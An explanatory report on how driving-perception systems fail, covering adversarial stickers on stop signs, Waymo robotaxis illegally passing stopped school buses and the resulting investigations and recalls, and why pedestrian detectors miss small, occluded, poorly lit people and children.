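Stickers are in one way more worrying than a bag over the sign, because people notice a covered sign and report it. If a sticker fools only software, human drivers will keep stopping, and every car with the same detector could miss the sign for weeks before anyone reports it.

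Ordinary damage can also make a detector misread a stop sign. *ShapeShifter* shows photographs of real stop signs, with graffiti, stickers or weather damage, that the detector misread but a person would recognise at once.

Researchers have had some success with defences. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) put stickers on a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four standard networks classified it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's defence did so in 12. But all four distances were under 5 metres. *AdROD* (2026) tested a defended detector in a simulated car against the redesigned pattern from the 2023 study. According to the paper, one version may recover the stop sign late if the attack does not show up immediately, which can delay braking.

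A defence against adversarial stickers can cause more misses than it prevents if it makes ordinary detection even slightly worse. Suppose 1 in 100,000 stop signs carries a sticker that would cause a miss, and a defence prevents all of these misses but raises the miss rate on ordinary signs from 0.49% to 0.50%. For every 100,000 signs, the defence would prevent one miss and cause ten. The true frequency of such stickers is unknown, but it would have to be more than about ten times the frequency assumed here for this defence to reduce total misses.

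A stored map avoids this trade-off for permanent signs. But *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* identified 13 popular car brands that offer sign recognition, and found evidence of a system that uses more than the camera in only one of them.

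## School-bus stop signs: the Waymo violations

When children get on or off a US school bus, its red lights flash and an arm with a stop sign folds out from its left side. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) notes that every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for these signals on a two-lane road without a median, but that the rules for wider or divided roads vary.

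A driver who has stopped at an ordinary stop sign may go once the way is clear, but a driver who has stopped for a school bus's stop arm has to wait until the arm folds away. A driverless car has to recognise the stop arm, which no map lists, and keep recognising that it still applies.

### Atlanta, September 2025

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta, on the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, the car first stopped, then turned right briefly to clear the front corner of the bus. It turned left across the front of the bus, passing the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper, close to children who were getting off. It then turned left again and drove down the whole left side of the bus, past the stop arm. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*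 (2025) reports that the local station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a bus that month.

Waymo said that the bus partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* adds that the company did not immediately say whether the car could see the children or the crossing arm. Waymo's explanation is plausible for the start of the manoeuvre, because the stop arm is on the far side of the bus. It is less plausible for the end, because stop arms normally have a sign on both faces and this one should have come into view as the car rounded the front of the bus.

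NHTSA opened its evaluation on 17 October with this one incident on file. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that there had been others. It was right, as Atlanta's schools recorded six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

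### Austin's count

Austin's school buses have cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Between the start of the school year and 20 November, they filmed Waymo cars doing this 19 times, or about 1.5 times a week, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers to Waymo. One car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

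The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). On 24 November, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

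Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates to fix the problem were in place. The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after that letter. But Waymo was sending the update to its cars in stages and didn't finish until 17 November. The latest of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Some or all of the five cars may not have received the update yet, so these cases alone don't show that it failed.

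Later cases are stronger evidence. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. On 19 December a camera filmed a Waymo car that slowed but did not stop completely while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a higher total.

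| Date of count | City | Waymo violations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2025 | Atlanta | 6 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin | 19 | Austin ISD |
| 1 December 2025 | Austin | 20 | CBS News |
| January 2026 | Austin | At least 22 | The Independent |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin | 24 | School Transportation News |
| 29 January 2026 | Austin | 23 | Blad |
| 29 January 2026 | Atlanta | 9 | Blad |

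The Austin totals start with the 2025–26 school year, and the Atlanta totals start in May 2025. It is unclear why the 29 January count is lower than the one from two weeks earlier.

### What Waymo says went wrong

Waymo filed recall 25E-084 on 10 December 2025, covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, so none had to go to a garage. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause.

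Waymo designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove past the bus's stop arm to clear the way.

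On this account, the cars detected the bus, since they had slowed or stopped for it. But they misunderstood the situation, because the bus was not waiting for them to move. They also acted wrongly, because the software prioritized clearing the way over staying put. The fix reversed that priority and included "other enhancements" around school buses, which Waymo does not describe.

Waymo's explanation can't cover every case. It links the fault to 12 citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause, or Waymo did not trace them to this one. The faulty release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, but Atlanta's cases go back to May. Waymo also writes that its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing stop arms, which implies that some cars were passing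 them before.

It is unclear whether the Atlanta video shows the first event that Waymo attributes to the fault. Both happened on 22 September, but Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and went on, while NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped. The recall report does not say where its event took place. If it was the Atlanta case, Waymo has given two explanations for it, a blocked view and a wrong prediction. Both could be true, but neither document combines them.

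An Austin school official told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop before approaching it. Video from the bus can't show which kind of failure caused the violations.

One hint that Waymo had doubts about recognition comes from a statement quoted by The Independent, in which the company said it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". It would be odd to collect that data if the only fault lay in how the cars' software prioritized driving rules, though Waymo may have done so as a precaution.

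### 12 January 2026

The NTSB began investigating the Austin cases on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary report of 3 March reconstructs one of them in detail, and the cause appears to differ from the one given in the recall.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane, no divider and a speed limit of 35 mph. It was daylight, with a clear sky and a dry road. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction.

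The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which a distant human advises the car without driving it: was this a school bus with active signals? Another vehicle went by in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

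The car had evidently detected the bus, and it was right to stop. The mistake was made by a human, who misinterpreted the signals. Nothing in the NTSB account suggests that the car moved to get out of the bus's way. The car had received the November update, if Waymo is correct that every car had it, but that update addressed a different error.

The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". It has not said what pictures were on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked at them, or whether they showed the stop arms. A strobing lamp is dark part of the time, so a single frame could show it unlit, but the strobing would not hide an extended arm. The report also does not give the car software's level of confidence that the signals were active.

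That last point matters because a human answer can be less reliable than it seems. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents answer correctly 98% of the time (both numbers are invented). In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. In the other 100, agents correctly answer "No" 98 times. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16%, are wrong, and a car that always obeyed a "No" would illegally pass a bus in those 18 cases.

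Driving on by mistake is also much worse than waiting by mistake, because the car may hit a child instead of only delaying traffic. It would be safer to let an agent's "No" overrule the car only when the car's own estimate is already low, or to require a second agent to agree. Waymo may have had such a check, but if so, it did not prevent this case.

A month earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA had told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria a car or remote agent uses to decide that the car may pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's answers were due on 20 January and do not appear to be public. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote agents, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine.

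Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report, with its findings on cause, 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would be between January 2027 and January 2028.

### Did the fix work?

On 25 March 2026, another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin while children were boarding. The NTSB added the case to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

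On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a company's remedy was adequate. It can lead to a further recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

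This is hard to reconcile with the published counts. The Austin and Atlanta school districts had reported a combined 25 violations by 20 November 2025, all from before the update was complete, and reported only about nine more over the following months. NHTSA must either know of many later incidents that the districts have not announced, or count differently. Its definition includes a car that passes a bus just as the stop arm begins to extend. NHTSA's total would help explain the difference, but it is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

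The fix could have reduced violations even if most of them came after it. If Waymo's cars committed 20 violations a month in the two months before the fix and 5 a month in the nine school months after it, there would be 40 violations before and 45 after, even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. A growing fleet would further increase the share that came after the fix.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, its cars have probably improved a lot. At the previous autumn's rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 27 in the roughly 18 school weeks between April and early November. But a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it, and Waymo reported in its recall that the first event it traced to the fault did not lead to a citation.

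The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer. Here, as in the stop-arm problem, a car has to follow a temporary instruction for as long as it applies.

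### Are human drivers worse?

Blad cites an estimate that human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, or about 230,000 times a day over a 180-day school year. The estimate is based on surveys by an association of state school-transport directors. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the bus besides the Waymo car.

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as claiming that the November updates had made the company's cars "better than human drivers" around school buses. In January he said that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and had not collided with anything in the Austin cases. The recall report says that Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass buses, but it gives no rates for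 either humans or Waymo.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports 24 violations by Waymo cars and more than 7,000 by all drivers, so Waymo accounted for about one in 290. Comparing Waymo with other drivers requires violation rates, which depend on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. Nobody has published that share. If it was one in 1,000, Waymo's cars broke the law about 3.4 times as often as the average vehicle, but if it was one in 100, they did so about a third as often.

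A fair comparison would divide illegal passes by encounters with a bus whose signals were active, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, on the same streets and at the same hours. Waymo has not said whether its "thousands of encounters" include buses whose signals were off. Bus cameras record drivers who pass but not those who wait. Counting only the first vehicle to reach the bus in each lane would also help, because on a narrow road a driver behind a stopped car can't easily pass and so appears to obey the law without having chosen to.

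Some passes are also more dangerous than others. Children were visible in seven of the 22 Austin cases that The Independent describes. Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which may make them less dangerous than a distracted driver passing at 35 mph. But the absence of collisions is weak evidence for this. Even if one pass in 20 ended in a collision, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none in the 32 cases that Austin and Atlanta had reported by late January.

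The Austin district says that 98% of drivers who receive one citation never receive another, whereas Waymo received more than 20. But an ordinary driver may meet a stopped bus only occasionally, and could avoid a second citation without having learned anything, while Waymo's fleet meets buses all day with the same software in every car. A more useful test would be whether the fleet's violations per encounter fell after each update. Calculating that rate would require the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requested from Waymo in a December letter.

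## Why detectors miss small, hidden and poorly lit pedestrians

Most of the Waymo cars that illegally passed school buses had apparently detected the bus, but a detector may never report a pedestrian at all. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLOv8x, a large detector, on KITTI, a collection of daytime street images from Germany. The detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly hidden ones and 27% of largely hidden ones.

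### Too few pixels

Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An adult 1.75 metres tall standing 50 metres away is 35 pixels tall in the image, and a child 1.10 metres tall at the same distance is 22. A pedestrian's bounding box is typically about a third as wide as it is tall, according to *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which presents images filmed from a car in 31 European cities. The adult's box therefore holds about 420 pixels and the child's about 165.

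The network then makes the grid coarser. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector that turns a 640 by 640 pixel image into feature grids ranging from 80 by 80 to 20 by 20 cells. Each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels in the finest grid and 32 by 32 in the coarsest. The table shows how much of each grid the two people occupy at 50 metres.

| | Adult, 1.75 m | Child, 1.10 m |
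|---|---|---|
| Height in the image | 35 pixels | 22 pixels |
| Fine grid (height × width) | 4.4 × 1.5 cells | 2.8 × 0.9 cells |
| Coarse grid (height × width) | 1.1 × 0.4 cells | 0.7 × 0.2 cells |

On the coarse grid, the child covers about a sixth of one cell, and the road or a parked car fills the rest. Detectors therefore look for small people on the fine grid. Even there, the child is less than one cell wide, so the grid can capture a rough upright shape but hardly separate legs.

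Shrinking the image beforehand makes this worse. If a detector reduces an image from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, the adult is 12 pixels tall and the child is 7, so the child is shorter than one cell of the fine grid.

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* measured the effect of size with Faster R-CNN, using miss rates averaged over several levels of false alarms. One version of the detector had a miss rate of 8.1% on mostly visible pedestrians taller than 40 pixels, but 17.1% on those between 30 and 60 pixels. A version trained without people under 40 pixels had a miss rate of 23.4% on the small group, compared with 16.6% for one trained with people down to 20 pixels. The two versions were almost equal on the larger pedestrians.

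### Hidden legs

Labellers of the EuroCity images drew each box around the person's whole body, estimating where the hidden parts were. A detector trained on such boxes learns that a person usually has a head near the top and legs near the bottom. If the person stands behind a parked car, the bottom of the box contains the car's bonnet instead of legs.

The last layer of many detectors adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a fully visible person scores 0.9, which corresponds to a sum of about 2.2. The legs contribute 2.5 to that sum, so if they are hidden, it drops to −0.3 and the score to 0.43. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the program discards the box around the person, even though the network responded to the head and shoulders.

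A detector can also put the box in the wrong place. If it draws a box around only the visible 40% of a person, the overlap with the full-body box is at most 0.4, so a test that requires an overlap of 0.5 counts the person as missed. A car could still use such a box to avoid the person, but it might misjudge the distance. At 50 metres, the visible part of the adult is 14 pixels tall, and software that mistook this for a whole adult would place the person 125 metres away.

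Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured which hidden body parts matter most for detection. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, each more than 60 pixels tall, from the EuroCity images. Five of the detectors were designed for pedestrians, two were general-purpose versions of YOLOv12, and one was a YOLOv12 further trained on pedestrians. The labels record whether each of 17 points on the body is visible. The study calls these points joints, although they include the eyes, ears and nose.

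For each joint, the researchers took the miss rate among people with that joint hidden and subtracted the miss rate among people with it visible. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average gap was 21.1 percentage points for the ankles, knees and hips, 12.2 for the wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. The detectors missed 22.5% of all the pedestrians on average.

These gaps cannot be added together. A car that hides someone's ankles usually hides their knees as well, so the gap for one joint partly reflects the others. The study also counts a joint as hidden when the person's own body covers it, so the eyes and nose of someone walking away count as hidden even though the back of the head is visible. The figure of 4.7 is therefore a poor guide to cases where a road sign hides the head. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* describes such cases as particularly hard,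 because training images rarely show them.

The gap for hidden ankles differed widely between detectors. It was about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN, one of the pedestrian detectors, and about 33 for the larger YOLOv12. Further training on pedestrians reduced the smaller YOLOv12's gap from about 33 points to 21, but its overall miss rate at the same threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

Low scores seem to cause most of these misses. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues removed the score threshold, the average miss rate fell from 22.5% to 6.8%, so about 70% of the people missed at the 0.25 threshold had a matching box that scored too low. Some of those boxes may have matched by chance, and a car that acted on every box would brake constantly.

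Posture also had an effect. The detectors missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front. They missed people with their legs straight and together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent. Someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on, and someone waiting at the kerb often has their legs together. The pattern remained when the researchers kept only people taller than 110 pixels. However, with the camera in the example, an adult about 29 metres away is only 60 pixels tall, so these results may not hold for people farther away.

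### People behind people

Other people hide pedestrians about as often as objects do. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) found that of the 2,549 pedestrians in the validation images of CityPersons, another collection of street scenes, 438 were largely hidden by other people, 364 by objects, and 130 by both together.

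In a crowd, the program can also delete a real person when it removes duplicate boxes. If two boxes have the same size and width *w*, and one is shifted sideways by *s*, their overlap is (*w* − *s*) ÷ (*w* + *s*), which exceeds 0.5 whenever *s* is less than a third of *w*. An adult's box is about 60 centimetres wide, so two people have to be within about 20 centimetres of each other sideways, as seen from the car. Adults walking side by side are usually farther apart than that, but when one is behind the other, the sideways gap can easily be that small. The deleted box usually belongs to the person behind, because hidden people tend to score lower.

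A child's box can escape deletion because it is smaller than an adult's. If the child and adult from the earlier example stand at the same distance and their boxes have the same proportions, the child's box has only 40% of the adult's area. Their overlap cannot exceed 0.4, so a detector with a limit of 0.5 will not delete the child's box because of the adult's. The boxes of two children of similar height can overlap by more than 0.5, so one of them may be deleted.

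Changing the limit doesn't solve the problem. In the EuroCity study, a program with a limit of 0.5 deleted boxes around pedestrians who were less than 40% hidden, yet left several boxes on other people because their poses produced boxes of different shapes. A lower limit would remove more of these duplicates, but it would also cause the program to miss more pedestrians.

Suppression also fails when the highest-scoring box is not the best-placed one. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that a visible head can give a box a high score even when it is very uncertain where the body ends. Suppression can then keep a badly placed box and delete a better one. Their detector lowers a box's score when its position is uncertain. Together with two other changes, this raised recall from 67.8% to 71.3% on CrowdHuman, a collection that averages 23 people per image, and from 51.3% to 52.9% on CityPersons.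 Precision also rose, and the detector needed slightly less computation than the one it was based on.

Detectors that need no suppression still miss people in crowds. RT-DETR, a faster descendant of DETR, detected 53.4% of the CityPersons pedestrians in the same comparison and used about ten times as much computation as DensePed-Lite. Shrinking the images to 640 pixels probably lowered all these recall figures, which cover small pedestrians as well as hidden ones.

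### Darkness, glare and blur

The number of photons a camera pixel collects fluctuates by roughly its square root, so a count of 10,000 varies by about 1% and a count of 100 by about 10%. If a dark coat reflects 5% less light than the hedge behind it, the coat's edge is clear at 10,000 photons but lost in the noise at 100. The network's first layers respond to such edges, so in dim light they pass little information about the coat to later layers.

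A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Suppose a child runs across the road at 3 metres per second, 20 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, the child's image moves 5 pixels, more than a quarter of its width. If the car is also turning at 20 degrees a second, the whole scene smears by about 12 pixels.

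Glare also reduces contrast. Low sun or oncoming headlights can push pixels to their maximum value, and light scattered in the lens and windscreen brightens the dark areas nearby. A pedestrian beside a headlight may then look much like the background.

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* compared day and night by training Faster R-CNN on collections of similar size. The table gives its averaged miss rates for mostly visible pedestrians.

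| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 14.5 | 33.4 |
| Night | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| Day and night | 14.6 | 23.1 |

Training on night images recovered most of the performance lost at night, so the detector trained on daytime images failed largely because it had not learned what people look like at night. But the images were taken in cities, where many of the streets were presumably lit. An image of a dark country road may contain too little information for any training to help.

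*DarkDriving* (2026), which matched day and night images of the same roads, also suggests that detectors do worse in the dark, though it tested them on cars rather than pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 1, a general-purpose detector scored 0.316 at night, and one trained further on the collection's daytime images scored only 0.166. Brightening the night images with a program trained on the matched pairs recovered part of the loss.

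*AegisBench* (2026) reports the most extreme result, from aerial search and rescue: a person detector found 2 of 759 people in 300 of the darkest images from a public collection of drone footage. This shows that a detector can fail almost completely in the dark, but the number doesn't apply to cars, because people look very different from above and the researchers had not retrained the detector.

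Crash data from production cars also show a difference between lit and unlit roads. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares cars with and without automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no fewer at night on roads without streetlights. A summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia puts the reduction at 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light. The crash records don't show whether a car missed the pedestrian or detected them too late to stop.

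Daytime tests are a poor guide to how well pedestrian autobrake works at night. Of the 12 vehicles that earned only a basic rating or no credit in IIHS's first night-time ratings, eight had one of the top two ratings in daytime tests, according to *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*.

Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians at night. In tests by the motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided none of the night-time impacts in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

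Clothing that helps human drivers notice a pedestrian can make a detector miss them. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of three 2023 car models with a dummy in various outfits. Safety+Health reports that the cars approached at 25 mph under three levels of road lighting, and two of the three hit the dummy on most runs. AAA's results with high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Bright reflective strips may cause these failures by overexposing part of the image and breaking up the outline of the body.

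### What helps, and what it costs

Training on more partly hidden people produced the largest improvement in detecting them. When the EuroCity researchers added people who were 40% to 80% hidden to the training data, the average miss rate for such people fell from 50.8 to 34.2. The miss rate for mostly visible people rose slightly, from 7.4 to 7.9.

Artificial occlusion helped much less. Onyenweaku and colleagues masked parts of training images so that the detector would learn to recognize pedestrians without seeing those parts. On the hardest KITTI cases, this raised average precision, a combined measure of precision and recall between 0 and 1, by 0.041. Masking made almost no difference on CityPersons and brought no gain on 350 street images from Lagos. This may be partly because cars and other people hide real pedestrians, while the masks were blank patches. KITTI and CityPersons also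 already contain hidden people, so masking added less to the training.

Part-based and visible-region methods teach the network to recognise the exposed part of a body separately, so that it can detect a person from the head and shoulders alone. Methods that use both a full-body box and a visible-part box require labellers to draw twice as many boxes. These methods do not guarantee better detection. MGAN, a detector designed for partly hidden pedestrians, had the highest overall miss rate of the eight detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested, and its miss rate differed by more than 30 points between pedestrians with hidden ankles and those with visible ankles.

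Higher resolution helps most with small people. Enlarging the EuroCity images by 1.3 times in each direction before detection cut the averaged miss rate for small pedestrians from 23.4 to 17.1. Enlargement adds no new detail, but it spreads each person over more cells and gives the detector more template boxes to match. The enlarged images have 69% more pixels, and the detector ran 66% faster on the originals. A sharper camera would add detail, but doubling its resolution in both directions quadruples the pixels to process.

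Thermal cameras detect the heat a body emits, so they work without visible light. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) argues that camera and radar braking systems work in good light but fail at night, when most pedestrian deaths occur. Ordinary glass blocks the infrared light thermal cameras need, so the researchers worked with a glass manufacturer to build a thermal camera into the windscreen. This adds an expensive part. Thermal cameras also show people less clearly on hot days, when the surroundings are close to body temperature.

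A cheaper approach uses infrared cameras only to prepare training data. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes a program that finds people in infrared images and transfers the labels to matching colour images taken in poor light. Detectors trained on those images need only an ordinary camera on the road, but they are still limited by what that camera can record.

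Combining several frames can recover a weak signal. Averaging four frames halves the random noise if the software first aligns them. Alignment is difficult when both the car and the pedestrian are moving. At 30 frames a second, four frames span a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Several frames also help with occlusion if the person's legs come into view between two parked cars.

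Onyenweaku and colleagues propose telling the car when a person is partly hidden, so that it can plan more cautiously. Their method estimates the person's distance twice, once from the height of the box the detector draws around them and once from a second network that estimates the depth of each point in the image. For a visible pedestrian, the two estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 metres. For a hidden one, they were 20.8 and 13.6 metres, because the depth network measured the object in front. Given one largely hidden and one fully visible pedestrian, the method correctly identifies which is more hidden about 91% of the time. But it works only on people the detector has already found, and the depth network took about six seconds per image on a laptop processor.

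### How well the best detectors find hidden people

Detectors miss very few people who are close and in plain view. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors and examined the 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the range that matters for emergency braking at 30 km/h. With each detector set to its best threshold, none missed more than one pedestrian. But at those thresholds, even the most selective detector produced 0.48 stray boxes per image, or about 14 a second at 30 frames a second, which later software would have to filter out.

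Heavily hidden pedestrians are much harder to detect. On CityPersons, this group consists of pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and less than 65% visible. The best averaged miss rate that Feifel and colleagues list for it is 32.6, by the 2022 detector F2DNet, compared with 8.7 for mostly visible pedestrians. Most of the earlier detectors they list scored between 44 and 53 on the hidden group, so detection has improved.

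The ranking of detectors can change with the data. Cascade R-CNN scores 36.9 on the heavily hidden CityPersons pedestrians, which is worse than F2DNet. But on the EuroCity images, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of all pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25, while F2DNet missed 11.4%. Cascade R-CNN also had smaller gaps for hidden joints. It was trained on several large image collections, which may explain part of the difference.

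More recent work has not closed the gap in detection between visible and hidden people. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) still lists dense crowds, severe occlusion and low light among the main challenges. The 27% miss rate for largely hidden people on KITTI dates from November 2026 and comes only from daylight images.

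## Why children and other under-represented people are missed more often

Detectors also do worse on people who rarely appear in their training images. Researchers have studied this mostly in children, who are smaller than adults and appear less often in street photographs.

### How training neglects rare groups

During training, a detector makes predictions on images that people have labelled. A formula called the loss turns each error into a number, and the training program adjusts the detector to reduce the average of these numbers.

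Suppose 7% of the people in the training images are children. Leaving aside everything else in the images:

average loss = 0.93 × loss per adult + 0.07 × loss per child

If an adjustment lowers the loss per adult by 0.01 and raises the loss per child by 0.1, the average changes by −0.0093 + 0.0070, or −0.0023. The program therefore keeps the adjustment, even though the detector gets worse on each child by ten times as much as it improves on each adult. The average would rise only if the increase per child were more than 0.93 ÷ 0.07, or about 13, times the decrease per adult.

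A large network can often get better at detecting both adults and children, but it needs enough examples. If 700 of the 10,000 people in the training images are children, perhaps a dozen of those children are crouching or riding a scooter. The network may memorise those dozen examples and still fail to detect a crouching child it hasn't seen before.

The usual loss also doesn't weight errors by the harm they could cause, so a child 10 metres in front of the car gets the same weight as an adult on a pavement 80 metres away.

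### Two studies of missed children

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) labelled the people in a set of street photographs as children or adults and compared how often 33 detection methods missed each group. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, as did three of the other nine. Across all 33, the miss rate for children was about 4 percentage points higher, or 1.3 times the rate for adults. For the best 24, the gap was 7 points. (The paper prints these gaps as 0.04 and 0.07 "percentage points", but its ratios show that they are fractions.)

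The test set had only 589 people, and about 41 of them (7%) were children, so one more or one fewer missed child changes the children's miss rate by 2.4 points. A gap of 7 points is about three children. The agreement between 24 methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same 41 children, and a few unusual postures could have caused most of the methods to fail. Only two of the 33 methods used deep neural networks.

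Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, using eight neural-network detectors on 8,311 images from four collections. Of the 20,115 people whose age they labelled, 591 were children. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, so they missed children 85% more often than adults. The paper gives the gap as "20.14%", which is the difference in percentage points.

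The eight detectors differed a great deal, as these five show:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

CSP has the smallest gap, but it missed almost twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. A developer who wanted to protect children should therefore compare the detectors' miss rates for children, at a tolerable number of false alarms, rather than their gaps. Similarly, the best method in Brandão's study missed children 1.83 times as often as adults, but it still found more children than the next-best method.

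The gap in miss rates between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. It was also larger at night, when the detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults, compared with 41% and 19% by day. However, the published percentages imply that the night images contained only 71 children.

Li and colleagues checked whether the imbalance between adults and children in the test images had distorted their results. They discarded up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap hardly changed, so the shortage of children in those images did not create it. This test can't show whether a shortage of children in the training images did, because the detectors were already trained.

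### Skin tone and sex

The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians about 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones, and the press repeated this result. In later versions, the detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people, a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction. It is unclear what produced the earlier figure. The introduction to one revised version still mentions significant bias by skin tone, which contradicts that version's results.

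The average of 0.44 combines detectors with different results. RetinaNet missed light-skinned people 3.9 points more often, while CSP missed dark-skinned people 3.4 points more often.

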